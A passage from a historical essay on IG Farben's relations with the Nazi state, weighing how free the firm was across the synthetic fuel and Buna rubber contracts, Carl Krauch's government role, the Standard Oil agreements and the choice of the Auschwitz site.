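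His best example is Degussa, a Frankfurt chemical company that was Germany's leading producer of metallic sodium and hydrogen peroxide. In early 1939 it applied to build a plant for each. Johannes Eckell, the official responsible for the chemical industry, refused the permits and building materials until 1942, too late for Degussa to finish either plant before the war ended. Degussa also planned a large central works to replace its scattered old factories. The government let it spend its own capital on this but otherwise withheld support, and Degussa revived the project only by adding formaldehyde production for military use. Only the formaldehyde part was ready when the Russian army arrived in 1945.

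The war made these delays worse, but Eckell had first refused in peacetime. He had once worked for the IG, and Degussa concluded that the IG had overtaken it in sodium because of his decisions. The Degussa case is strong evidence that officials could decide what a private firm built, but it does little to show that they held back the IG, which gained from the same controls.

In reply to such arguments, Buchheim and Scherner wrote that a firm could keep making its usual products if it exported them, because the regime needed foreign currency. Hayes accepts this but thinks the option was often unattractive. The mark was overvalued and the export subsidies were cumbersome, so firms generally earned more per unit at home. Göring's threats in October 1938 support his view, since exporters would hardly have needed threatening if foreign sales had paid well.

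The most telling evidence about the IG itself is a cash crisis in 1938 and 1939. Its spending on new plant, mostly for autarky and rearmament, had exceeded depreciation and seemed likely to exhaust its reserves. Hermann Schmitz, who had succeeded Bosch, announced spending cuts, but they soon fell well short. Several division heads cared more about expanding with state support than about the company's overall finances, and they had allies in government and the military. Hayes calls the outcome "indirect socialization", meaning that a firm stays private but loses control over what it produces. Buchheim objected strongly to the term.

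Schmitz could not control his company's investment, but the division heads who defeated him wanted the plants and were not acting under threat. The episode supports Hayes on how far the state's influence reached, and Buchheim and Scherner on how much some managers welcomed it.

### The 2009 exchange and Hayes's later book

The German Historical Institute's *Bulletin 45 (Fall 2009)* printed Hayes's lecture with a reply by Buchheim and Scherner (2009), also called *Corporate freedom of action in Nazi Germany*, and a short *Rejoinder* by Hayes (2009). The debate continued, and in 2021 the historian Lutz Budraß published an essay on how much freedom firms had in Nazi rearmament.

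Hayes returned to the subject in *Profits and Persecution* (2025), a short synthesis covering about 120 large companies. In a 2026 review, the historian Kim Priemel summarises the book as describing an unequal bargain. The regime used pressure and open force to bring big business into line, but it needed the firms' capital and know-how and treated them far better than it treated the labour movement. Firms that had relied on exports lost foreign markets and came to depend on the state as a buyer, but rising orders and profits made up for the loss. Hayes finds "remarkably little friction" between firms and the state over preparations for war. He says executives later took part in the use of forced labour and the murder of the Jews out of both self-interest and the force of circumstance.

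Priemel is surprised that the book leaves out the Mannheim historians, whose findings he considers compatible with Hayes's own. The book's reference list includes Hayes's 2009 lecture but no work under Buchheim's name. The omission matters because "little friction" fits both accounts. Managers would have cooperated quietly whether they liked the contracts or had learned from Salzgitter what resistance led to.

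### The removal of the IG's Jewish directors and staff

Buchheim and Scherner's argument is about investment and production, not the dismissal of Jews. The dismissals are still a useful test of it, because they show whether the IG acted before the state applied pressure and how much room it had to resist.

The IG's managing board had lost its Jewish members before Hitler took office, so neither Nazi threats nor Nazi contracts can explain the loss. Hayes (2023), in a lecture also called *Profits and Persecution*, attributes the falling number of Jewish directors across German business mostly to deaths, mergers and smaller boards. He names the IG between 1925 and 1932 as the one significant case in which antisemitism appears to have played a part. Any Jewish directors who remained at the IG in 1933 must have sat on the supervisory board.

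In the spring of 1933, Nazi Party activists in factories across the country pushed companies to dismiss Jewish managers and replace Jewish workers with unemployed Nazis. On the day of the April boycott of Jewish shops, the party's economic policy chief demanded that the national industry association remove all Jews from its governing board. The association's president, Gustav Krupp, begged Hitler to withdraw the demand. Hitler refused, and Krupp gave in over the protests of several colleagues.

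Bosch did more than most. As late as May 1933 he tried in person to persuade Hitler and other leading Nazis that persecuting Jews would damage Germany, but failed. Between May and August he worked with Krupp and Carl Friedrich von Siemens on a memorandum to the economics ministry making the same case. The finished text, which had no effect, endorsed the government's aims and asked it to proceed slowly and avoid economic disruption.

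Bosch kept his post until 1935, so his protest did not bring immediate dismissal. Other businessmen fared worse that spring. Nazi officials confiscated the industrialist Paul Reusch's shares in a Munich newspaper and arrested his lawyers when they protested. The battery maker Günther Quandt went to jail during a corruption inquiry, and the cigarette maker Philipp Reemtsma ended attacks on himself by paying Göring three million marks. None of them was in trouble for defending Jews, but anyone considering it could see how the regime might treat them.

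Most large firms did not test whether they could refuse. According to Priemel's summary, Hayes's book shows them quickly dismissing Jewish employees and colleagues, in whatever order best suited the business. The IG did not finish removing Jews from its board until 1938, five years after the Nazis took power, so it evidently had some room to delay. It may have used that room only to keep useful people. By 1938 the state was working out how to take the Petschek mines, and official recognition as a "German company" was obviously valuable to the IG.

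On this subject, Hayes puts more weight on early choices than his argument with Buchheim and Scherner would suggest. He thinks executives decided how they would act within the first 18 months of Nazi rule, and probably within the first six. Many disliked attacks on Jews they knew but shared the prejudice against Jewish immigrants and left-wing intellectuals. Because they had put up only a half-hearted defence in 1933, they had no persuasive or safe grounds for objecting later. Fear contributed, but the IG's record before 1933 suggests it was not the only reason.

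### Where the facts could decide

For any particular IG plant, the two positions part on three points of fact:

- Who proposed it? Buchheim and Scherner expect the company to have brought most projects to the government. Hayes expects officials to have forced the pace and sometimes the location, even when the company liked the product.
- Who bore the risk? A firm that held out for a guaranteed price or profit had some power to bargain. If it put its own money into a plant that it expected to lose money, pressure is the more likely explanation.
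- What did refusal cost? The firm might have lost only the contract, or it might have faced a state-backed rival, the seizure of property or the prosecution of its managers.

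## Synthetic fuel: who wanted it and who carried the risk

The gasoline contract of December 1933 was the IG's first big agreement with the Nazi government, more than three years before Göring took the Salzgitter ore fields. If the government had to frighten the company into making fuel, the negotiations and terms should show some sign of it. The terms make sense only given the fuel's cost, which depended on the chemistry.

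### How Leuna made gasoline from lignite

By the Second World War the IG had divided hydrogenation into two stages. The first turned coal into oil, and the second turned the oil into gasoline. British investigators who questioned Leuna's engineers described both in a report called *Hydrogenation*.

Leuna used lignite, a soft brown coal that was more than half water by weight, from the IG's own open pits. The plant dried the lignite with a little catalyst, a by-product of aluminium manufacture, and ground it with recycled heavy oil into a paste. Pumps forced the paste and hydrogen into a row of steel converters at 230 atmospheres. The reaction gives off heat, so the temperature rose quickly from 430 to 490°C, and the operators blew in cold gas to stop it rising further. If the converters ran too hot, they made more gas and asphalt and less fuel. Coke also formed around grains of sand in the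 coal, making small balls that the engineers called "caviar" and that the operators had to drain off continuously.

Some of the heavy liquid that came out went back into the paste, and the rest went to ovens that recovered its oil. The lighter products went to the second stage, where they passed as vapour over solid catalysts. One catalyst, made of tungsten and nickel sulphides, removed nitrogen and most of the oxygen. Another, made of tungsten sulphide on a type of clay, split the larger molecules into gasoline at about 400°C.

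Leuna got 46 tons of motor gasoline or 40 tons of aviation gasoline from 100 tons of coal, not counting the coal's water and ash. Each ton of motor gasoline took about 5.4 tons of wet lignite and 200 kilograms of hydrogen, and the plant needed more coal to make the hydrogen and run the machinery. *Treibstoff der Systeme*, a history of German energy policy, puts the requirement for hard coal somewhat lower, at five tons per ton of gasoline.

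The rival Fischer-Tropsch process, which two German chemists discovered in 1923, breaks the coal down completely. Steam turns it into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, and a catalyst recombines these into liquid fuel at about 200°C and no more than 20 atmospheres. This pressure is much easier to handle, but the gas plant made up about half the cost of a factory. Bütefisch told British officials that Fischer-Tropsch fuel cost about 20 percent more than fuel from the other process, according to the British Intelligence Objectives Sub-Committee's *Synthetic Oil Production in Germany* (1946). The prices he quoted, 32 pfennigs a kilo against 24 or 25, imply about 30 percent.

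Bütefisch had spent his career on hydrogenation, so he may have judged the competing Fischer-Tropsch process too harshly. But Stranges, in *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45*, agrees that only hydrogenation made high-quality gasoline, while Fischer-Tropsch plants were better at making diesel oil, lubricants and waxes. That difference mattered a great deal to an air force. Krammer thinks the IG's influence also helped hydrogenation win official backing, since the company owned the process.

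### Who asked for the contract

Bütefisch testified at Nuremberg that the request came from the government, which wanted to save foreign currency. In the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Volume VII*, he recalls the economics ministry's position as "We ask you to produce 350,000 tons", with a guarantee in return. Krauch likewise told the tribunal that Gottfried Feder, a Nazi state secretary, had asked him whether the IG could make more gasoline. Krauch said he replied that Leuna had to stay at about 100,000 tons for financial reasons.

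Both men were on trial for helping Germany prepare for war, so they had an obvious reason to say that the government had asked first. But during the company's fuel talks with the Nazis in late 1932, Bütefisch and a colleague, Heinrich Gattineau, had visited Hitler and complained about attacks on synthetic fuel in the Nazi press. According to an opinion in the records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Hitler assured them that the attacks would stop and that he would support the programme. Krammer reports that the IG also negotiated with the government of Kurt von Schleicher, Hitler's predecessor as chancellor, for guarantees against losses on new fuel plants, so it evidently wanted a guarantee from whichever government would give it one.

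The same opinion dates the start of Leuna's large-scale expansion to the spring of 1933, months before the contract. If that is right, the managers were confident enough of support to start building without a signed guarantee, and apparently did not need to be pressured. The much larger quantity may still have been the ministry's idea, as Bütefisch said.

### What the contract promised

The IG agreed to raise Leuna's output to 350,000 tons of gasoline a year, about three times what the plant was making. Krammer gives the deadline as December 1935. A British minister, citing IG figures in Hansard, put production in 1933 at 100,000 to 120,000 tons, with only 25,000 tons coming directly from lignite and the rest from tar, crude petroleum and other materials.

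In return, the Reich guaranteed sales and a minimum price of 18.5 pfennigs a litre for ten years. The Reich would pay the IG the difference if the market price was lower, and the IG would hand over the excess if it was higher. The price was meant to leave the company a profit, which popular accounts put at 5 percent. That figure is poorly documented, and Bütefisch spoke at his trial only of a "guaranteed surplus".

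If Leuna sold the full 350,000 tons, the IG would receive 87.5 million marks a year at the guaranteed price of 18.5 pfennigs a litre. A litre of gasoline weighs about 0.74 kilograms, so 350,000 tons is 473 million litres. The table shows where the money would come from at three prices. The lowest, 5.2 pfennigs, is the 1931 world price given in *Treibstoff der Systeme*. The middle one adds that year's import duty of 129 marks a ton, or about 9.5 pfennigs a litre. The highest is four pfennigs above the guarantee.

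| Market price per litre | IG's income from sales | Payment under the contract | IG keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 pfennigs | 24.6 million marks | Reich pays 62.9 million | 87.5 million |
| 14.7 pfennigs | 69.5 million marks | Reich pays 18.0 million | 87.5 million |
| 22.5 pfennigs | 106.4 million marks | IG pays 18.9 million | 87.5 million |

The IG's income is the same in every row. The taxpayer makes up the difference when gasoline is cheap, and the Reich collects the excess when gasoline is expensive and drivers pay more. The duty raises the market price, which moves much of the cost from the taxpayer to the driver.

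By December 1936, Krammer writes, the duty had reached 270.90 marks a ton, or about 20 pfennigs a litre, so an importer who got his gasoline for nothing would still have had to charge more than the IG's guaranteed price. World oil prices were also recovering, and from 1936 the price of synthetic gasoline was above the guaranteed minimum. Bütefisch thought the Reich had paid the IG only about 6 million marks under the contract, and the IG had paid the Reich 91 million. The Reich thus made a direct profit of about 85 million marks, mostly at the expense of people who bought fuel.

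The IG still carried one serious risk, that its costs might stay too high. *Treibstoff der Systeme* puts the price of synthetic gasoline in 1931 at 23 pfennigs a litre, well above the guarantee. If that was roughly what it cost to make, the IG would have lost 21 million marks a year on 350,000 tons. Both sides must have expected a bigger plant to be cheaper to run, and they were right. By 1943 and early 1944, a ton of aviation gasoline cost Leuna 200 marks to make, according to *Hydrogenation*, and the IG got 340 marks for it and 310 for a ton of motor gasoline.

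From these prices the investigators estimated that Leuna's fuel earned the IG about 80 million marks a year. This looks too high, because about 40 percent of the output was diesel oil, which sold for roughly half as much. The profit on the gasoline alone comes to about 47 million a year. Even that is half of what the company paid back to the Reich over the whole contract, so by then the limit on its profits can't have been very strict. A costs expert at Leuna said the high return compensated the IG for what it had spent developing the process.

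All this fits Buchheim and Scherner's account well. The IG had a product the government wanted, said it could not afford to make more, and got a guarantee that removed most of its commercial risk. But Hayes also thinks the Nazis preferred inducements where they worked, so the contract is not strong evidence against him. Because the IG did not want to refuse, we cannot tell from the contract what would have happened if it had. The contract also made the company more dependent on the government, because once Leuna had tripled in size, the IG had far more to lose if the government ended the guarantee or cut the duty.

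### The lignite producers who had to pay

The government treated the owners of Germany's lignite mines differently. On 21 September 1934 Schacht, by then economics minister, told the main producers that they must set up a joint company to make 400,000 to 500,000 tons of synthetic gasoline a year. None volunteered, and a week later he issued a decree that let him force lignite firms into associations. He put the ten most important firms into one association, which founded Braunkohle-Benzin AG, or Brabag, on 26 October.

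The lignite companies had to pay for Brabag's four plants, at Böhlen, Zeitz, Magdeburg and Schwarzheide. The Schwarzheide plant used the Fischer-Tropsch process. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Volume VIII* records that the IG co-founded Brabag and licensed its hydrogenation patents to it. Bütefisch became a director. The IG also mined lignite, but it had a technology to sell, while most of the others could contribute only coal and money, so making them pay for the plants gave the IG customers for its process.

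Brabag is good evidence for Hayes's argument, because the firms refused and the state overruled them within a week. Hayes describes it as the main example, until 1937, of what could happen to firms that did not cooperate. But Brabag cannot explain the IG's own contract, which was signed nine months earlier. The two cases probably differ because the state needed different things from the firms. It could make a mining company pay for shares, but it would have found it much harder to force the IG's chemists to make a difficult process work.

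Some of the reluctance later faded. *Treibstoff der Systeme* finds that lignite companies were more willing than hard-coal companies to expand as the government wanted, because they expected demand for lignite to keep growing after the war. The state had to force them to start, but they were later willing to expand partly for commercial reasons.

The IG also turned down at least one fuel project. Bütefisch told interrogators in 1946 that it took no part in the Blechhammer hydrogenation plant in Silesia because it had already invested as much in synthetic oil as it wished to. A syndicate of Silesian coal owners built the plant with government money instead. Bütefisch mentioned no punishment for refusing. His account is fairly credible, since an IG manager who wanted to blame the state for everything would hardly have volunteered that his company could decline. But the refusal was limited,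 because by then the IG was already building other fuel plants with government money, including one at Auschwitz.

### Output and the bombing of 1944

German production of synthetic fuel rose from 108,000 tons in 1933 to 476,000 in 1936 and 1,434,000 in 1939. (*Treibstoff der Systeme* prints these figures as millions of tons, evidently a slip for thousands.) At the outbreak of war, according to Krammer, hydrogenation plants could produce 1,227,000 tons a year and Fischer-Tropsch plants 240,000. Despite this growth, output was not nearly enough for a long war. Even by the most optimistic German estimate, the country had only 5.2 months' supply of motor fuel.

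Output was highest in 1943. Bütefisch told the British Intelligence Objectives Sub-Committee that hydrogenation produced 3.4 million tons that year and Fischer-Tropsch 430,000, out of a total German oil production of 7.1 million. Hydrogenation therefore supplied about 48 percent of domestic production, but a smaller share of Germany's total oil supply, which included imports from Romania. Leuna made about 600,000 tons a year, less than a fifth of the hydrogenation total. Many of the other plants belonged to other companies, so the IG's process mattered more to the war than its own fuel output did.

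The air force depended on hydrogenation much more heavily. Almost all German aviation gasoline came from synthetic fuel plants, and *German Oil Production*, a report by British investigators, called the hydrogenation plants' contribution "overwhelming". Aviation fuel production nearly doubled from 966,000 tons in 1940 to 1,917,000 in 1943, according to Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption*, an enthusiasts' compilation.

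On 12 May 1944 American bombers attacked Leuna and other hydrogenation plants, and returned to Leuna later that month. Parramore's *The Combined Bomber Offensive's Destruction of Germany's Refined-Fuels Industry* quotes the armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalling that he warned Hitler there would soon be no fuel production "worth mentioning" if the raids continued. Hydrogenation plants were hard to protect because they were large and could not be shut down quickly. When a surprise raid hit Leuna in July, the operators had no safe way to drain the converters, and the paste inside turned to coke. The plant switched some units from coal to tar, but further raids kept interrupting production.

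The government sent workers and materials to repair the plants, but bombers often hit them again within days. Krammer estimates that by September slave labourers made up about 30 percent of the fuel industry's workforce. By the end of the war the hydrogenation plants were producing about 3 percent of their peak output.

Krammer nevertheless argues that the bombing did its main damage by wrecking the transport system. He cites postwar estimates that the industry lost only 13 percent of its productive capacity. Bütefisch disagreed, saying that railway damage seriously hampered production only in the Ruhr and that tank wagons were plentiful once the army's retreat in Russia had shortened the supply lines.

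Bütefisch is more convincing on this point, because he headed the organisation that coordinated fuel production and because capacity is a poor measure of a bombed plant's output. Even if most of Leuna's equipment survived a raid, the plant could produce nothing until workers had repaired the pipes and cleared the converters. Even Krammer accepts that the raids left the air force with about a tenth of the minimum aviation gasoline it needed.

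Other historians give more weight to the Allied armies' capture of Germany's sources of natural oil. The loss of Romania in the summer of 1944 made the shortage worse, but Bütefisch noticed a severe fall in synthetic production as soon as the May raids began. The raids also cut nitrogen output. Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production* describes the resulting shortages of munitions, fertiliser and synthetic rubber.

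## Synthetic rubber and the Four Year Plan: who was directing whom

The IG had wanted a guarantee for its gasoline from any government that would give one, but the Nazi government was in more of a hurry for rubber than the company was. When they signed a rubber contract in 1937, the IG manager Carl Krauch was already helping to run the government's planning, which makes it harder to say who was directing whom.

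### How coal became rubber

Natural rubber came mainly from plantations in Southeast Asia. In the First World War the blockade cut Germany off from them, and Bayer's early synthetic rubber could not make up the loss. Streb (2004), in *Der transatlantische Wissenstransfer auf dem Gebiet der Synthesekautschukforschung in Krieg und Frieden*, shows how closely later research followed the price of natural rubber. Bayer gave up its research after the war because natural rubber was cheap. From November 1922 Britain restricted rubber exports from its colonies, and the price eventually reached 72.5 cents a pound. The new IG resumed the research in 1926.

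Rubber consists of long chains of small molecules. The IG built its chains from butadiene, a gas. At first its chemists used sodium to join the molecules, and "Buna" combines the first letters of butadiene and *Natrium*, the German for sodium. According to the polymer teaching site PSLC, this rubber was expensive and worse than natural rubber. The chemists then joined the molecules in an emulsion instead. This was cheaper but took weeks, until they found catalysts that cut the time to a few hours. In 1929 they combined butadiene with styrene to make Buna S, the type used for tyres.

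Getting butadiene out of coal took several steps:

1. An electric furnace heats lime with coke to make calcium carbide: CaO + 3C → CaC₂ + CO.
2. Water turns the carbide into acetylene, a gas with two carbon atoms: CaC₂ + 2H₂O → C₂H₂ + Ca(OH)₂.
3. Acetylene reacts with more water to form acetaldehyde, and two acetaldehyde molecules join to make a four-carbon chain.
4. Adding hydrogen to this chain and then removing water leaves butadiene.

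The IG's second Buna plant, at Hüls in the Ruhr, made its acetylene in an electric arc rather than from carbide, using a process the IG had begun developing in 1928 (Evonik, *A very special synthetic rubber*).

Buna was expensive to make. At Schkopau, the first large plant, 100 kilograms of Buna S cost 216 marks in 1939 and 138 marks in early 1944, or about 39 and 25 cents a pound at the official exchange rate. Natural rubber sold in New York for less than half the 1939 figure. The official rate overvalued the mark, so the real gap was smaller, but Buna could not have competed without help. American plants, which came to make their butadiene from petroleum, cut the cost of the same rubber to 13.6 cents a pound by 1948.

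Buna S was also too hard for the tyre makers' existing machines, and they had not solved this problem when the IG signed its contract. Even later, Buna S could not fully replace natural rubber in many uses.

The IG therefore had good reason to wait. It had a working laboratory product, but the price of natural rubber had collapsed since the 1920s and the firm's customers could not process the substitute. The army, which needed tyres, had much the same reasons for caution. The air force was keener, and Erhard Milch, state secretary at the Air Ministry, had been courting Krauch since 1933 because he wanted the IG to make aviation gasoline and Buna.

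### The plan of 1936 and the rubber contract

A shortage of foreign currency ended the hesitation. Rearmament needed more imported raw materials than German exports could pay for. By 1936 the government could either slow rearmament and export more, or make substitutes at home. Flachowsky (2015) explains in *Das Reichsamt für Wirtschaftsausbau als Forschungsbehörde im NS-System* that Hitler and the armed forces would not accept a slower pace. In April Hitler gave Göring authority over raw materials and foreign currency, and Göring set up a small staff of air force officers and industrialists.

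In August Hitler wrote a memorandum demanding that the economy be fit for war, and the army ready to fight, within four years. He wanted the fuel problem solved in 18 months and called for mass production of synthetic rubber. He dismissed the cost of such materials as irrelevant. The government announced the Four Year Plan on 9 September, and in October Göring took charge of carrying it out. His raw materials staff grew into a permanent office whose work ranged from research to building factories. By the end of 1937 it oversaw more than 1,300 works and pilot plants.

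The IG began building a synthetic rubber plant at Schkopau in 1936 and signed the contract in the summer of 1937. Streb says it began building under government pressure. The plant was to make 24,000 tons a year. The IG paid about half the construction costs, and the Reich lent the rest at 5 percent interest. If the tyre makers could not use the rubber, the Reich would take the whole output, up to 30,000 tons a year. It also guaranteed a price that covered production costs, depreciation and interest on capital, with an extra payment for research. As with gasoline, the Reich made up any shortfall in the market price and collected any excess.

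These terms protected the IG better than the fixed price in the gasoline contract, because the rubber price was recalculated every six months from the plant's accounts. Yet the IG still put up about half the money, although it could have tried to hold out for full state funding. When the American government wanted Buna plants in 1942, the country's rubber companies would not invest their own money, so the government paid for all 15 and leased them out for a dollar a year each. The IG evidently saw a future for the product. Hayes agrees that it expected Buna to pay in the long run, but sees no reason to think it would have expanded as fast as the state demanded if it had not feared for its monopoly.

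### Carl Krauch's two positions

Krauch was the IG's leading expert on synthetic fuel and one of the strongest advocates for producing it. In June 1933 he had written a paper on German fuel supply that already took the possibility of war into account. He and Bosch had been close, but Hayes writes that they came to represent opposing ideas of the German economy, Bosch's liberal and Krauch's nationalist.

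In 1936 Krauch became head of research and development on Göring's raw materials staff. That summer he and colleagues on loan from the IG drew up plans for each raw material that mattered in war. Hitler based his August memorandum partly on these plans, so IG employees had influenced the Four Year Plan before it began.

Eight of the first nine industry representatives on Göring's staff came from the IG. Many of the department heads and specialists in the office that succeeded it were also IG employees. Most held honorary posts, and the IG continued to pay them. Krauch never left the company. He was on its managing board when he took the government job and later chaired its supervisory board.

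Krauch's government powers grew quickly. In the summer of 1938, during the crisis over Czechoslovakia, Göring had him write a new production plan focused more narrowly on war. On 22 August Göring made him plenipotentiary for chemical production, with authority over oil, rubber, light metals, gunpowder, explosives and poison gas. In December 1939 Krauch also became head of the Reich Office for Economic Expansion, the successor to the raw materials office. This gave him control of research and planning as well as construction and output.

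Other officials saw the conflict of interest at once. In August 1936 someone in the finance ministry questioned whether one company's employees should see so much of future policy on raw materials and currency. Rival firms suspected that Krauch used his position to help the IG, and Flachowsky thinks they were right. In 1941 Krauch's office stopped a Magdeburg company, Fahlberg-List, from building a carbide factory, even though carbide was essential for Buna and in short supply. The office gave only flimsy reasons, and the IG was greatly expanding its own carbide production at the time. Fahlberg-List suspected the IG's influence but could not prove it. Something similar had happened to Degussa two years earlier, when a former IG employee in Berlin blocked its plans.

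### How much of the plan was the IG's?

*The I.G. Farben Company Presents Its Synthetic Rubber Buna*, from German History in Documents and Images, notes that some historians call the whole programme the "IG Farben Plan". The label could mean that IG men designed the plan, or that the IG got most of the money. The staffing supports the first meaning, at least for chemicals. The second is doubtful, judging by Flachowsky's breakdown by field of the financing for the raw materials office's projects between October 1936 and November 1937.

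| Field | Investment (million marks) | Share of total | Of which from the Reich's budget (million marks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral oil | 628 | 49.7% | 1 |
| Iron and other metals | 259 | 20.5% | 12 |
| Chemicals | 187 | 14.8% | 90 |
| Textiles, energy, wood and other | 189 | 15.0% | 11 |

The chemical plants on the list made up only 15 percent of the total, so the IG's share depends mostly on oil, where Brabag and the coal companies were also building. Leuna later made a little under a fifth of Germany's hydrogenation fuel. If the IG accounted for a fifth of the oil investment and all of the chemicals, its share would be about 25 percent. If it accounted for half the oil investment instead, its share would be 40 percent.

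These rough estimates cover one year and leave out the IG's work in light metals and fibres. But they show how the company could dominate chemical spending and still receive well under half of the total. The name "IG Farben Plan" fits only the chemical part, since the rest included a great deal of iron and steel.

The table also shows that nearly four fifths of the state's budget money went to chemicals, where it covered almost half the cost. Oil got almost nothing from the budget, because companies could borrow or use their own money. This fits the two contracts, since gasoline, unlike Buna, had a ready market by 1937.

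The state depended heavily on the company for research. From 1937 to 1944 the IG spent 806 million marks on research, nearly six times the 140 million that Krauch's office and the economics ministry provided. Flachowsky warns that the IG's figure may include expensive pilot plants, so the true ratio could be lower.

### Standard Oil and the American rubber shortage

The IG's agreements with Standard Oil of New Jersey show how much control the company still had over its own knowledge. In the mid-1920s, Standard's managers feared that American oil would run out. They wanted hydrogenation because it could also produce more gasoline from heavy crude, and a visit to the Ludwigshafen laboratories in 1926 impressed them.

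On 9 November 1929 Standard and the IG divided their fields. Standard got the IG's oil processes, including synthetic gasoline, for the world outside Germany. In return it recognised the IG's priority in chemicals and, according to PSLC, handed over Standard stock worth about $35 million. In 1930 they formed a joint venture, Jasco, to develop new processes that touched both fields. Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII* records Jasco's aim as equality, "50-50", though the partner that contributed a process took a five-eighths share in it and the other took three eighths.

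The partners kept secrets from each other. Streb shows that the IG gave Standard the recipe for Buna S but held back the methods for making it on an industrial scale. Standard discovered butyl rubber in 1937 by building on German work with a refinery gas, and at first hid the discovery from the IG so that Standard would get the credit.

By then the German state was restricting what the IG could share. In October 1938 the economics ministry allowed the use of Buna patents and know-how abroad but required its consent before any fundamental new knowledge was passed on, according to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. In September 1939, after the invasion of Poland, the partners met at The Hague and separated. Standard took over the IG's shares in Jasco and the patents for the United States, the British Empire and France, while the IG kept the patents for most of the rest of the world. When Standard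 again asked how to make Buna S in a factory, the IG refused to explain, saying the government had forbidden it.

The agreements became a scandal in the United States after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and cut off the supply of plantation rubber. On 25 March 1942 Standard settled an antitrust case, paying $50,000 and opening its Buna patents to general use. The next day Thurman Arnold, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told a Senate committee under Harry Truman that the agreement had caused the rubber shortage. He argued that Jasco's terms had let the IG refuse licences to American firms (IPBiz, 2005). Standard's president replied that America could not have made synthetic rubber without what his company had learned from the Germans.

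Both men exaggerated. The agreement did hold up other American firms that wanted licences. But the patents were no longer an obstacle by the time of the settlement, because their owners had pooled them on 19 December 1941, as Time reported. Before Pearl Harbor the American government had no plan for a synthetic rubber industry. Streb's output figures show how quickly production grew once the government paid for one.

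| Year | Buna S made in Germany (tons) | Buna S made in the United States (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 20,576 | – |
| 1941 | 65,889 | 231 |
| 1942 | 94,166 | 3,781 |
| 1943 | 110,569 | 185,175 |
| 1944 | 97,493 | 680,992 |

American companies managed this without the IG's full factory methods, so their lack of know-how cannot have been decisive. The lack of a customer probably mattered more, since nobody would build a large plant for a rubber that cost more than natural rubber unless a government paid for it. The IG had faced the same problem before 1936.

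The quarrel also caused trouble in Germany. A Standard executive boasted in print of how much Standard had gained from the partnership, and the IG had to defend itself to the Nazi government. In a memorandum of June 1944, the IG falsely claimed that it had never given the Americans any technical information on Buna. One of its managers later admitted to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that the IG had informally given Standard some know-how. He had denied this when Krauch's office asked him about it in 1942, because he feared an investigation of himself and his colleagues. "These things were not a joke in Hitler's Germany," he testified. He was on trial and had reason to stress his fear, but he was also admitting that he had lied.

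### Company men in a government office

That exchange suggests that the IG did not simply run Krauch's office, since a senior IG manager would then hardly have needed to lie to it. Krauch's authority came from Göring, who could take it away. Economics ministry officials complained that Krauch regularly justified his "exaggerated demands" for research money by citing Göring's supposed wishes. Göring said in 1946 that he had deliberately kept chemicals out of the ministries' control because he considered them the centrepiece of the plan.

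The army also had influence over the work. Under an agreement in the tribunal's records at the Mazal Library, it placed a permanent representative on Krauch's building staff and could use his technical inspectors. The IG's factories already had war production tasks before the fighting began, so on 3 September 1939 the company's liaison office with the military only had to tell them to switch over.

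The Nuremberg indictment, by contrast, said that the IG had often taken the initiative with the government, and it quoted von Schnitzler's statement that modern war "would be unthinkable" without what German chemists had achieved under the plan. That statement shows that the IG was important, but not that it was in charge. The work of Krauch's group in the summer of 1936 is better evidence for the prosecutors, because the group was telling the government what German industry could make. Hitler might have been less ambitious about rubber and fuel if the experts had told him that his deadlines were impossible.

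But the state, not the IG, made the decision to rearm quickly, which made the substitutes necessary. In *Industry and Ideology*, Hayes argues that the company consistently failed to influence national policy outside its field of expertise. Inside that field it had a great deal of influence. The state decided roughly how much fuel and rubber it wanted and how soon, while men on the IG's payroll worked out how to make them and had a large say in which firms could build. Krauch could favour the IG over Fahlberg-List without risk to himself, since Göring got his carbide either way, but he could not have let the IG expand at the pace that suited its finances.

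The strongest evidence of state control would be a case in which the IG accepted something that clearly harmed its interests. Buna at Schkopau does not qualify, because the terms were good and the company believed in the product. Hayes thinks the site chosen for the fourth Buna plant comes closer. He believes the IG gave in to the state's insistence on Auschwitz because it feared that refusing would endanger its rubber monopoly.

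## The Auschwitz plant and forced labour

The state wanted the IG's fourth Buna plant in Silesia, in the east of the Reich, but it is less clear that the state insisted on Auschwitz. Enough records survive from the winter of 1940–41 to follow the choice of site almost week by week.

### How the IG chose the site

Fritz ter Meer discussed a rubber plant in eastern Germany with the economics ministry as early as 1938. On 2 November 1940 the ministry approved more Buna capacity and told the company to find a site in Silesia, according to the judgment in *The IG Farben Trial* (US Military Tribunal Nuremberg, 1948). BASF's *Forced Labor at the I.G. Farben Factory in Auschwitz* attributes the demand for an eastern site to the army, which wanted the plant out of reach of Allied bombers.

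Otto Ambros, the IG's technical expert on Buna, led the search. On 16 January 1941 he explained his reasoning to Schlesien-Benzin, a fuel company considering sharing the site. According to the meeting notes in the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Volume VIII*, Ambros expected a Silesian plant to cost about 150 million marks, three times as much as extending the works at Hüls. He had dropped Breslau because it was too far from coal. The IG was about to acquire coal mines at Pless, and on the map, a spot by the railway between Auschwitz and the village of Monowitz looked suitable, with enough water and probably lime.

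A director of Schlesien-Benzin told the meeting that 2,000 Germans, 1,000 Jews and 7,000 Poles lived in the town, and that the Jews and Poles would have to leave to make room for the factory's staff. He expected a concentration camp for them nearby, according to the notes as the Nuernberg Military Tribunal later quoted them. He mentioned the camp as a place to put the displaced residents, not as a source of workers. The SS, which ran the camps, had already opened one at Auschwitz the year before.

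At the end of January the regional governor in Breslau tried to win the plant for Rattwitz, in Lower Silesia. The IG's chief engineer, Santo, told him that coal and lime were much closer at Auschwitz. The governor raised the prospect of lower taxes and cheaper rail freight, and said Upper Silesia already had too much industry competing for labour. In a memorandum of 10 February, printed by the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Santo also noted that the SS planned to expand the camp and that the IG might employ its prisoners after talks with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. The IG received a letter, marked as dealt with on 16 February and held in the tribunal's records, saying that the plant would go to Auschwitz.

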